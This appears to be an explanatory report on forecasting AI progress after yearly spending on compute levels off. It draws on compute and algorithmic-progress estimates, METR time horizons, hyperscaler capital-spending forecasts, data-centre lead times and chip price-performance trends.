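# Forecasting AI Progress When Spending on Compute Stops Growing

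## What drives AI progress, and what it means for investment to stop growing

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do and when. Most methods start from compute, the computing power that developers use to build and run AI. Developers have bought far more compute every few years, partly because chips improved and partly because they spent more. Chips may keep improving for a long time, but spending cannot keep multiplying, because it would eventually exceed what AI companies can earn or borrow, and later the size of the economy.

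A spending plateau begins when yearly spending on AI compute stops growing but does not fall. Forecasters want to know whether AI will reach decisive capabilities (the usual example is doing AI research without human help) before the plateau begins. If it does not, they want to know how fast progress will continue on a flat budget.

### From dollars to capability

Forecasters count compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the number of operations that go into training one model, and it is the product of three quantities:

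training compute = dollars spent on compute × compute per dollar × share of that compute given to one training run

Price-performance is the amount of compute a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an article by the research group Epoch AI, put it at roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar around 2023. At that price, a developer that spends $1 billion on compute in a year and gives a tenth of that compute to its largest model can train the model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Some of the remaining compute serves customers, and some is experiment compute, which staff use to test ideas before they commit to a final training run.

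So far this is true by definition. How training compute translates into capability is an empirical matter, because it also depends on how well the developer uses the compute. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute. In an example from an Epoch AI newsletter essay, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b does much better than its older GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, although OpenAI used about the same training compute for both. The gap corresponds to a two- to fivefold efficiency gain per year.

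Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If new methods match an old model's performance with a third of the operations, a developer that adopts them gains as much as one that keeps the old methods and triples its chips. Capability is then a function of effective compute.

Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress precisely. The estimates collected in the essay range from 1.1× to 300× per year, including their error bars. The essay's best guess is about 10× per year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The term "algorithmic progress" is a little misleading, since much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

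Because the quantities multiply, their growth factors multiply too. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that over one year the developer above doubles its spending, price-performance improves by 40%, the share stays at a tenth, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for any given capability to a third. Training compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 = 2.8, to 1.12 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and effective compute grows by a factor of 2.8 × 3 = 8.4. If spending stays flat and everything else is the same, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.4 × 3 = 4.2.

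In this example, the plateau halves the yearly growth multiplier from 8.4 to 4.2 but slows progress by only about a third. Forecasters usually plot capability against the logarithm of compute, assuming that each doubling brings a roughly similar gain, and the plateau reduces growth from about 3.1 doublings a year to about 2.1.

That answer assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year, which they may not. Researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, and the compute for those experiments comes out of the same budget. Some methods also help only at large scale. Epoch AI's framework article notes that in chess engines and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, better algorithms have contributed about as much as better hardware. It tentatively concludes that faster hardware also drove the algorithmic progress, since the similar contributions would be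 an odd coincidence if algorithmic ideas came from thought alone. If algorithmic progress drops from threefold to twofold a year when spending levels off, effective compute will grow 2.8-fold a year, or 1.5 doublings, which is less than half the original pace.

Forecasters also need to track the share of a developer's compute that goes to a single training run, because that share cannot rise above 100%. A developer that raises it from 10% to 20% doubles the compute for its largest run without spending more, but it can do this only a few times, and each increase leaves less compute for experiments and customers. A forecaster who treats such an increase as part of a lasting trend will overestimate future progress.

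### Four events that people call a stop

Talk of AI investment "stopping" runs together four events with quite different consequences.

The main subject of this report is a spending plateau, in which yearly spending levels off while chips keep getting better. With price-performance improving by 40% a year, a flat budget buys twice as much compute after about two years. Compute therefore keeps growing, but much more slowly than when spending was also rising.

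Spending may also fall, for instance because investors lose patience. Developers can still buy as much compute as before, or more, if chips improve enough to offset the cut. In the running example, a budget could shrink by more than a quarter in a year and still buy as much compute as the year before. But a deep or sudden cut would lead some developers to go out of business or abandon planned training runs.

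A halt in compute growth is more severe than a plateau in spending. While chips improve by 40% a year, spending must fall by about 29% a year to keep compute purchases constant. A binding legal cap could also hold compute constant, as could a plateau in spending if chips stopped improving. Some forecasters model constant compute, and anyone who reads their results as forecasts for constant spending will expect too little progress.

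Lastly, physical constraints can limit the growth of compute even while money is plentiful. If factories cannot make enough chips, or power companies cannot connect enough data centres, buyers bid up prices and each dollar buys less compute. Spending may then keep rising while compute barely grows, so someone tracking only budgets would miss the plateau. New factories and power plants would relieve such a shortage, but they would not help a developer that has run out of revenue.

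### Time horizon as a measure of capability

Effective compute is an input, so a forecast also needs a measure of what AI systems can do with it. The most common is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI's time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the AI completes with a stated probability.

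To measure an AI's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

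A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI runs; the AI typically finishes several times faster than a person. Nor does it mean that the AI can do whatever an employee does in two hours, since METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in that time without knowing the project. Solving a thousand one-hour problems does not amount to a longer horizon, because each problem is still only as difficult as one hour of work.

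METR originally found, in March 2025, that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which means it grew a little more than threefold each year. That figure is now out of date, though many forecasts still use it as the slow case. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the trend. The doubling time over the whole period was still seven months, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

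Part of the speed-up may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January revision, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Developers can multiply their spending on it quickly only while it is a small part of the budget. The same limit applies to the share of compute given to one training run.

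No such slowdown had appeared by late November 2026, although by then METR was having trouble measuring the best models. In January, Cotra had guessed that the record would be 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within two months METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Intervals get this wide when a model passes nearly every task in the set. Since May METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks. The long tasks are also the least well measured, because METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more.

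METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer and more open-ended tasks and adds that capabilities relevant to AI R&D "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the best models is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

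| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | Cotra |
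| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | not given | Faisal |

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the estimate of any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats the analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

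Even a steady doubling time does not necessarily mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, but that above 30 minutes, longer tasks are harder. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was already above it, so some of the apparent acceleration after 2023 may be an artifact of the time-horizon scale. This effect does not explain the gains since early 2025, which were above 30 minutes.

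METR's time horizon may not reflect how well models do ordinary work. Its older tasks have answers that a computer can check, and developers find tasks of that sort the easiest to train models on. The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. But the newest models rated "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

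*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to estimate the gap using data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the horizon that benchmarks imply for a model is 33 times the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times the one Google observed. The exact ratios deserve little trust, because the benchmark horizon is itself extrapolated from a composite score. If the gap is about 33-fold, closing it would take five doublings, or a year and a half at 3.6 months each. It would take almost three years if a plateau stretched the doubling time back to seven months. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, in which case closing it would take even longer.

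Developers have recently begun to publish another measure, pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as a test of how well a model compresses text before any reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that, on OpenAI's figures, loss has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Measuring loss doesn't require a supply of ever harder tasks, but it leaves out everything that models learn in the later stage of training. There is also no obvious way to convert loss into work done, so most forecasters still express their results as a time horizon.

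### The steps of a forecast

A forecast of AI progress after a spending plateau goes through the following steps.

1. The forecaster estimates when spending will stop growing, from developers' budgets and revenue and from the time it takes to build data centres.
2. Expected improvements in price-performance then give the compute that a flat budget can buy each year, and the forecaster checks whether there is enough training data to use it.
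3. Next comes the rate of algorithmic progress, which the forecaster adjusts for slower growth in experiment compute and for any research that AI systems can take over from people.
4. Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, which a fitted trend or a simulation converts into a capability such as a time horizon.
5. Since every input is uncertain, the forecaster repeats the calculation under different assumptions and describes a small number of distinct futures.
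6. Each of those futures gets a probability, with reasons.
7. When new budgets, chips or capability measurements come in, the forecaster changes the probabilities.

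## When spending growth would end: budgets, revenue and construction times

The simplest way to date the end of spending growth is to extend the cost of training runs until nobody can pay for them. Educating Silicon's *The limits of dollar scaling, and four scenarios for near-future AI* (2024), a blog essay, does this starting from OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost roughly $100 million to train. It assumes that the cost of the largest run grows tenfold every two years:

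cost of the largest training run = $100 million × 10^((year − 2023) ÷ 2)

The formula gives a cost of $1 billion in 2025, $10 billion in 2027, $100 billion in 2029 and $1 trillion in 2031. Educating Silicon compares these costs with very large budgets. The years in the last column come from the formula.

| Budget | Size | Year in which one training run costs as much |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation | $25 billion | 2028 |
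| Yearly income of a big technology company | $30–100 billion | 2028–2029 |
| Cash held by a big technology company | $50–150 billion | 2028–2029 |
| Apollo programme | $280 billion | 2030 |
| Green subsidies in the US Inflation Reduction Act | about $400 billion | 2030 |
| OpenAI's proposal for chip factories and power | $7 trillion | 2033 |
| World GDP | $100 trillion | 2035 |

The largest of these budgets is 4,000 times the smallest, yet the trend passes all of them in about seven years. A budget ten times larger allows only two more years of growth, so the choice of ceiling matters much less than the growth rate. If costs grew 2.2-fold a year instead of 3.2-fold, the trillion-dollar run would come around 2035.

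Educating Silicon expected commercial funding to grow for only a few more years, because shareholders would rebel long before a company put all its cash or income into AI. Rivalry between states might then multiply budgets by another 10 to 100 times, which would extend the trend by two to four years.

### What companies have spent since

Developers seldom publish the cost of a training run, so the best check on the extrapolation is their total spending. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware for the second phase of its Colossus data centre. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 2.2-fold, from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. OpenAI could easily have afforded the $1 billion training run that the trend implies for 2025, but its budget was growing more slowly than the trend. The cost of training runs can grow faster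 than a developer's budget only while they take up a rising share of it.

Spending by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud services, has also grown more slowly than the formula. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows their capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) rising from $154 billion in 2023 to $777 billion in 2026, a fivefold increase in three years, compared with 32-fold for the extrapolated training run. The comparison is loose because these companies also buy equipment for other purposes and use it for several years.

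However, companies are spending well beyond the point at which Educating Silicon thought shareholders would stop them. The trade publication CIO Dive reports that Amazon pledged $200 billion and Google $185 billion for 2026 alone. Microsoft raised its outlook to $190 billion, according to TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026). Each figure exceeds the top of the essay's range for a company's entire cash holdings. So the essay probably assumed costs would grow too fast and certainly set the limit on company spending too low, and both errors make it predict that the money will run out too early.

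### Longer construction times

Epoch AI expects growth to slow long before anyone runs out of money. A thousand times more compute would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn. Investors are therefore likely to scale up perhaps tenfold at a time, releasing products built with the new compute and checking the returns before paying for the next step. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion at once in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

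Each step also takes longer than the one before. Epoch AI defines the lead time as the time between planning a project to build a new model and deploying the model, and estimates how it grows as a developer needs first more chips, then new buildings, and finally new chip factories. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing.)

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
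|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A developer can rent hundreds of chips within days, but Meta needed six months to add 10,000 to one of its clusters. Data centres can take months or years to build. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, while Meta expects to finish its Hyperion site in 2029 or 2030, four to five years after starting. The last row of the table applies because $300 billion might pay for tens or hundreds of millions of GPUs, but TSMC, the main manufacturer, made only one to two million of Nvidia's H100 GPUs in 2024.

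Together, the rows suggest that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had a little over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. At 2.2-fold growth a year, that stock would reach $1 trillion around 2030. The accumulating delays push the date to around 2035, which implies average growth of only about 1.5-fold a year. The one-year figure is uncertain. In its closing caveats, Epoch AI uses eight months per tenfold increase instead, and says the true figure could be four months.

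Under this forecast, growth would slow, but a developer would still buy more compute every year. The forecast covers all of a developer's compute, and Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for one or two more years if developers gave them a larger share of it.

The weakest premise in Epoch AI's argument is that investors wait for one data centre to earn returns before ordering the next. They might learn to predict those returns from benchmarks, or simply order without waiting. They seem to have done the second. On Vanguard's figures, hyperscaler spending grew by 73% in 2025 and by 87% in 2026, when Epoch AI's argument implied a slowdown.

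Some data centre construction is behind schedule, though people dispute how much. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, rejects the claim that half of the US data centres planned for 2026 are late. But it reports that one Oracle site has been delayed to 2029 because it lacks a gas pipeline.

### Why the date depends on AI progress

A better model brings in more paying customers. Investors fund more compute because of this revenue, or because they expect it, and developers use the compute to train a better model. As long as this cycle continues, a spending limit estimated from current cash or income will be too low.

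Suppose investors let a developer spend up to four times its revenue on compute. The developer has $10 billion in annual revenue and spends $20 billion. If spending triples each year while revenue doubles, the ratio of spending to revenue rises from 2 to 3 after one year and would reach 4.5 after two, so the developer hits the limit during the second year. After that, spending can grow only as fast as revenue, doubling each year. If revenue also triples each year, the ratio stays at 2 and spending never reaches the limit. In either case, spending levels off only when revenue does.

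A forecaster who fixes the plateau at 2028 and then asks how far AI will have got by that date overlooks the effect of AI progress on spending. Funding tends to continue when AI improves quickly, while disappointing models cut off the funds that might have improved them. This makes the range of plausible outcomes wider than it would be if AI progress and the plateau date were independent. The link is imperfect, because a model can do better on benchmarks without earning more, and a rise in interest rates can stop a data centre from being built however good the models are.

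Slower revenue growth can reduce expected spending on compute. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) gives three reasons: the leading AI developers were adding recurring revenue more slowly, financing had tightened, and 5.8 gigawatts of US data centres had been delayed.

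Because a large data centre takes two years or more to build, companies have to invest before they know how much revenue future models will earn. They have little to base that decision on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers anything from a plateau in capabilities to rapid acceleration plausible, and finds little agreement among experts about which is most likely. It also warns that technical limits or energy bottlenecks could hold back capabilities despite large investments.

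The same report cites forecasts that supplies of energy, chips and data would allow training compute to grow 125-fold by 2030, but those forecasts do not list money among the constraints. If the growth takes five years and chips provide 40% more computation per dollar each year, the largest run would still cost about 23 times as much. Some experts expect capital to become harder to obtain after 2030.

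If AI investments fail, spending may fall rather than level off. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in June 2026 that disappointing returns could cause a sudden withdrawal of financing and a long bust (Masoni, 2026, *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*, Reuters).

### Spending forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts for the next year or so have mostly gone up. In October 2025, the market research firm TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast that eight large cloud providers would make more than $520 billion in capital expenditures in 2026. By May 2026 the firm's forecast for the year was $830 billion, though it had added a ninth company, ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that the forecast reached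 $957 billion in October, more than double the 2025 level, with a further 60% rise to over $1.5 trillion forecast for 2027. The nine companies are Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

Higher prices account for part of the increase in spending. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to grow by more than 90% in 2027 but shipments by about 36%, so the average server would cost about 40% more. The extra money would pay partly for better machines and partly for more expensive components, especially memory chips.

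Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reports a TrendForce estimate that memory will take 47% of cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Since TrendForce expected at the time that total spending would grow by 50% in 2027, spending on everything else would fall by about 9%. The 68% may well be too high, because it comes to about $1 trillion, more than TrendForce's forecast for all AI servers including their memory. Even so, a forecaster who converts the 2027 budgets into compute at 2025 prices will greatly overestimate the compute.

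Most forecasters expect growth to fade in later years. Masoni reports that in July the bank UBS predicted hyperscaler spending would rise by 76% in 2026, 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028. After inflation, 6% is close to a plateau. The analyst consensus in Vanguard's chart is flatter still, at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030.

Dell'Oro Group, another market research firm, expects spending on all data centres worldwide to reach $1.7 trillion by 2030, according to Business Journal Daily's *AI boom will drive data center capital expenditures to $1.7T by 2030*. But it also expects spending to pass $1 trillion in 2026, so even this optimistic forecast implies average growth of at most about 14% a year from 2026 to 2030.

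| Forecaster | Covers | 2026 | 2027 | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, October 2026 | nine cloud providers | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | not given | EconoTimes |
| UBS, July 2026 | hyperscalers | $673 billion | about $840 billion | about $890 billion in 2028 | Masoni |
| Analyst consensus | hyperscalers | $777 billion | $1.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion in 2030 | Vanguard |
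| Dell'Oro | all data centres | over $1 trillion | not given | $1.7 trillion in 2030 | CIO Dive; Business Journal Daily |

### The autumn sell-off

In the autumn of 2026 investors turned against the companies that build data centres with borrowed money. The most exposed are the neoclouds, which rent out AI chips and have no other large business. Thoelcke (2026), in *AI Cloud Crash Puts CoreWeave and Nebius on Sale*, reported in early November that two of the best known had lost about half their market value in a month. Lenders had already reduced their lending, and worldwide issues of AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh (2026), in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*.

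In December, Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, cut its forecast of spending by neoclouds and data centre developers between 2027 and 2030 by about 40%. *Bloomberg Intelligence Slashes Neocloud Spending Outlook 40%* (Prior, 2026) gives the new total as about $755 billion, which implies an earlier forecast of about $1.26 trillion and a cut of roughly $500 billion over the four years. The analysts blamed the cost of capital and trouble getting permits, and saw no weakening in demand. Some of CoreWeave's bonds were yielding around 18%, and the company raised $3 billion by selling shares instead of borrowing.

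Spread over four years, the cut removes only about $125 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what analysts expect the hyperscalers to spend. On the day neocloud shares fell, shares in Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta rose, because these companies can pay for much of their building from other businesses. A plateau in total spending would require the hyperscalers to stop raising their budgets too. CFi.CN's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026) reports that the chief economist of Apollo, a large investment firm, thinks growth in their AI spending may have peaked, but spending can keep rising for years after its growth rate peaks.

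### Whether spending will keep growing

The best argument for continued growth is that analysts have consistently underestimated AI capital spending, a pattern noted in Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest more than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). Consensus forecasts in 2025 implied a slowdown that did not happen. In the six months to February 2026, analysts raised their 2027 forecasts for the 14 largest listed data centre developers by 56%, according to BNEF's *AI data center build advances at full speed*.

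Demand for compute also looks strong. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that companies renting out chips have customers lined up for years to come. Dell sold $16.4 billion of AI servers in the quarter to July 2026 and had $95 billion in unfilled orders, almost six quarters of sales at that rate.

OpenAI alone had planned to spend $1.4 trillion on data centres (ComSoc Techblog, 2025). In 2026 Anthropic committed about $45 billion to the neocloud Nscale and $35 billion to another, Lambda, according to *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026). *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang clash over neocloud survival* (Liang, 2026) reports that Musk expects many of the more than 200 neoclouds to fail or merge, while Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says that demand for them has beaten expectations and that the shortage of funding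 will pass. Nvidia sells chips to the neoclouds and has invested in CoreWeave.

A sceptic might reply that orders and commitments deserve little weight because they are themselves a form of spending. Dell's backlog and Anthropic's contracts depend on the buyers' ability to pay, which depends in turn on what customers will pay for AI. *AI infrastructure spending* (Dina, 2026) reports that the research firm Gartner sees spending running ahead of revenue and considers $3.5 trillion of that spending at risk of a write-down, which is when a company admits that an asset is worth less than it paid.

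The main argument for a plateau is about cash. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts that the six largest hyperscalers will spend more than their operations bring in during both 2026 and 2027. They can borrow the difference, but bond buyers have become less eager. Masoni reports that bids for the big technology companies' debt fell from nearly five times the amount on offer in February to less than twice the amount on offer by July.

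Equipment also wears out or becomes obsolete. ComSoc Techblog reports an estimate that $2 trillion of AI assets, losing about 20% of their value each year, would cost five hyperscalers $400 billion a year, more than their combined profits in 2025. The estimate assumed they would take until 2030 to add that many assets. By TrendForce's figures, the nine providers it covers will spend more than $2 trillion in 2026 and 2027 alone. Without fast revenue growth, a company in this position needs much of its budget just to replace old chips.

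Local politics may also slow building. In July New York halted construction of large new data centres for one year, the first US state to do so.

Governments could in principle keep spending growing after companies stop, and Dell'Oro already counts government-backed projects among the sources of growth. But the tenfold to hundredfold increase that Educating Silicon hoped for in 2024 is no longer available. Parekh puts the AI build-out at 3.6% of US GDP, compared with a peak of 2.2% for the railroads, so even a tenfold increase would take more than a third of the economy. A government determined to win a race might double or triple total spending, which would add one or two years of growth at the rates of 2025 and 2026.

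A reasonable central case is that yearly capital spending levels off at between $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion around 2028. Analysts' forecasts have often been too low, so a forecaster should give substantial probability to growth continuing into the 2030s, especially if AI developers' revenue growth speeds up again.

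## Chips and training data after spending levels off

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculated how much a spending plateau would slow the growth of compute. The calculation starts from the largest groups of chips that developers had assembled, or planned to assemble, to train a single model. (The A100, H100 and Blackwell are successive generations of Nvidia chips.)

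| Year | Training system | FLOP per second | Cost | Training compute it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s (GPT-4) | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | not given | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2028 | projected | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 2030 | projected | not given | $770 billion | not given |

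The last column assumes that a training run lasts three and a half months and uses 40% of the chips' top speed. For 2026 that gives 1.1 × 10²¹ × 0.4 × 9.2 million seconds, or about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The speed of a system rises about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Most of this growth comes from spending, since the cost of a system rises 2.35-fold a year. Nesov thought a $140 billion system "borderline plausible" for 2028, but doubted that anyone would pay $770 billion for one in 2030 unless AI had become much more capable by then.

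If spending stops growing at $140 billion, only price-performance is left, and it improves about 1.4-fold a year. The largest system would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. At the slower rate, the time needed to repeat that is

ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

so the second 2,000-fold increase would last until about 2050. In doublings, growth falls from 1.8 a year to just under 0.5.

The first part of the projection has held up. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, compared with about 1.1 million for Nesov's projected 2026 system. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest known site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year.

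The 2028 figure looks less reliable. It equals 15 million H100s, but Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million in January 2028, compared with about 6 million on the seven-month trend. Nesov also wrote in the discussion below the post that systems of this size, which need about 5 gigawatts, would probably not appear until 2029 to 2031. Such a delay would lengthen the period of fast growth but not change the growth rate afterward.

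### Objections to the 22-year estimate

Nvidia sells its chips for far more than they cost to make. If demand stopped growing, competition might force the price down, and a flat budget would then buy more. One reader of Nesov's post expected this to cut the cost of a data centre by 30–60%. Nesov accepted about 60% as an upper limit. That figure is based on a breakdown in which each H100 costs $49,000, including its share of the building and network, and up to $31,000 of that is margin.

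A cut of that size would save about 2.8 of the 22.5 years. But it can happen only once, and if it happens before 2029, it would speed up the fast period further and make the slowdown sharper. According to a later comment, Nvidia's margin is only a quarter of the cost of a data centre. If so, eliminating it entirely would save less than one year.

Another reader started from the supply of chips instead of the money:

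growth in training compute = growth in performance per area of chip × growth in chip production × growth in the share of chips used for one run

For the next few years, this reader estimated growth of 1.35 × 1.65 × 1.5, or about 3.3-fold a year, which is close to Nesov's figure. After spending levels off, the share of chips stops rising, and the reader expected growth to slow to 1.2 × 1.3, or 1.56-fold a year. At that rate, a 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years.

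AI chip production has less room to grow than the reader inferred from AI's 5–10% share of TSMC's most advanced manufacturing capacity. According to the March issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the four largest designers of AI chips used 12% of the world's advanced logic production in 2025, but about 90% of its high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. Manufacturers can use spare logic capacity for AI chips only as fast as they expand memory and packaging.

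Nesov replied that world chip production does not determine how large a system one company can afford. Chips are also becoming more complicated to make, so the cost per unit of area probably won't fall. Nesov nevertheless reached almost the same growth rate by projecting company budgets. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year, three or four times as much. If AI budgets recover similarly, a leading company in 2050 might spend $420 billion a year and put two years of spending into one $840 billion system. Each year, budgets would grow by about 10% and compute by about 1.55-fold, which brings the end of the second 2,000-fold increase forward to around 2045.

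So the two sides disagree mainly about whether budgets will stay completely flat for decades, and very little about chips. Nesov expected the 10% to come unevenly, with a painful fall in investment in the early 2030s and then faster growth from a lower base. The $80 billion figure is also out of date. Amazon alone pledged $200 billion for 2026, so the same comparison today would suggest a somewhat faster recovery.

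A more worrying objection is that chips improve because their makers fund research from chip sales. If sales level off, research budgets will too. If each improvement is also harder to find than the one before, price-performance could almost stop improving. That would reduce growth for as long as the plateau lasted, whereas lower margins would help only once.

Nesov answered that 1.4 is an anchor for prediction, taken from a trend that has continued despite many earlier reasons to expect it to end. New chip technology takes many years to develop, so the research that companies paid for in the 2020s might keep the trend going through the 2030s. That argument is plausible for one decade but gives little reason to expect the trend to last for a second. If price-performance did stall, the slowdown would be worse than Nesov calculated.

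### How fast chips are getting cheaper

Nesov took the 1.4 from an older Epoch AI trend and checked it against the prices of whole systems in 2024 and 2026, which gave 1.42. Newer Epoch AI data give a higher figure, with performance per dollar rising 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% interval: 36% to 66%). At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar by dividing the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars.

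| Yearly growth in compute | Basis | Years for a 2,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.36-fold | low end of Epoch AI's interval | 25 |
| 1.4-fold | Nesov's post | 23 |
| 1.49-fold | Epoch AI's central estimate | 19 |
| 1.55-fold | 1.4-fold, with budgets growing 10% a year | 17 |
| 1.66-fold | high end of Epoch AI's interval | 15 |

Three years is a short period for measuring a trend, and the improvement was very uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. But a longer comparison supports the central estimate. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys 37 times as much computing power, which is also a rise of 49% a year over the nine years.

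The same data show how much Nvidia's margin matters. Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. Google designs the chip itself and pays only its manufacturing partners, so the comparison favors the TPU. A developer that switched from Nvidia's chips to its own could get much of this gain, but again only once.

Epoch AI counts only the price of chips and takes their speed from the makers' specifications. A flat budget also has to cover servers, buildings and power, whose costs may fall more slowly. Epoch AI's data also stop at the end of 2025, before memory prices rose steeply. For the first years of a plateau, 1.4-fold is therefore still a sensible assumption, or 1.5-fold if memory prices come back down.

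### Why installed compute slows gradually

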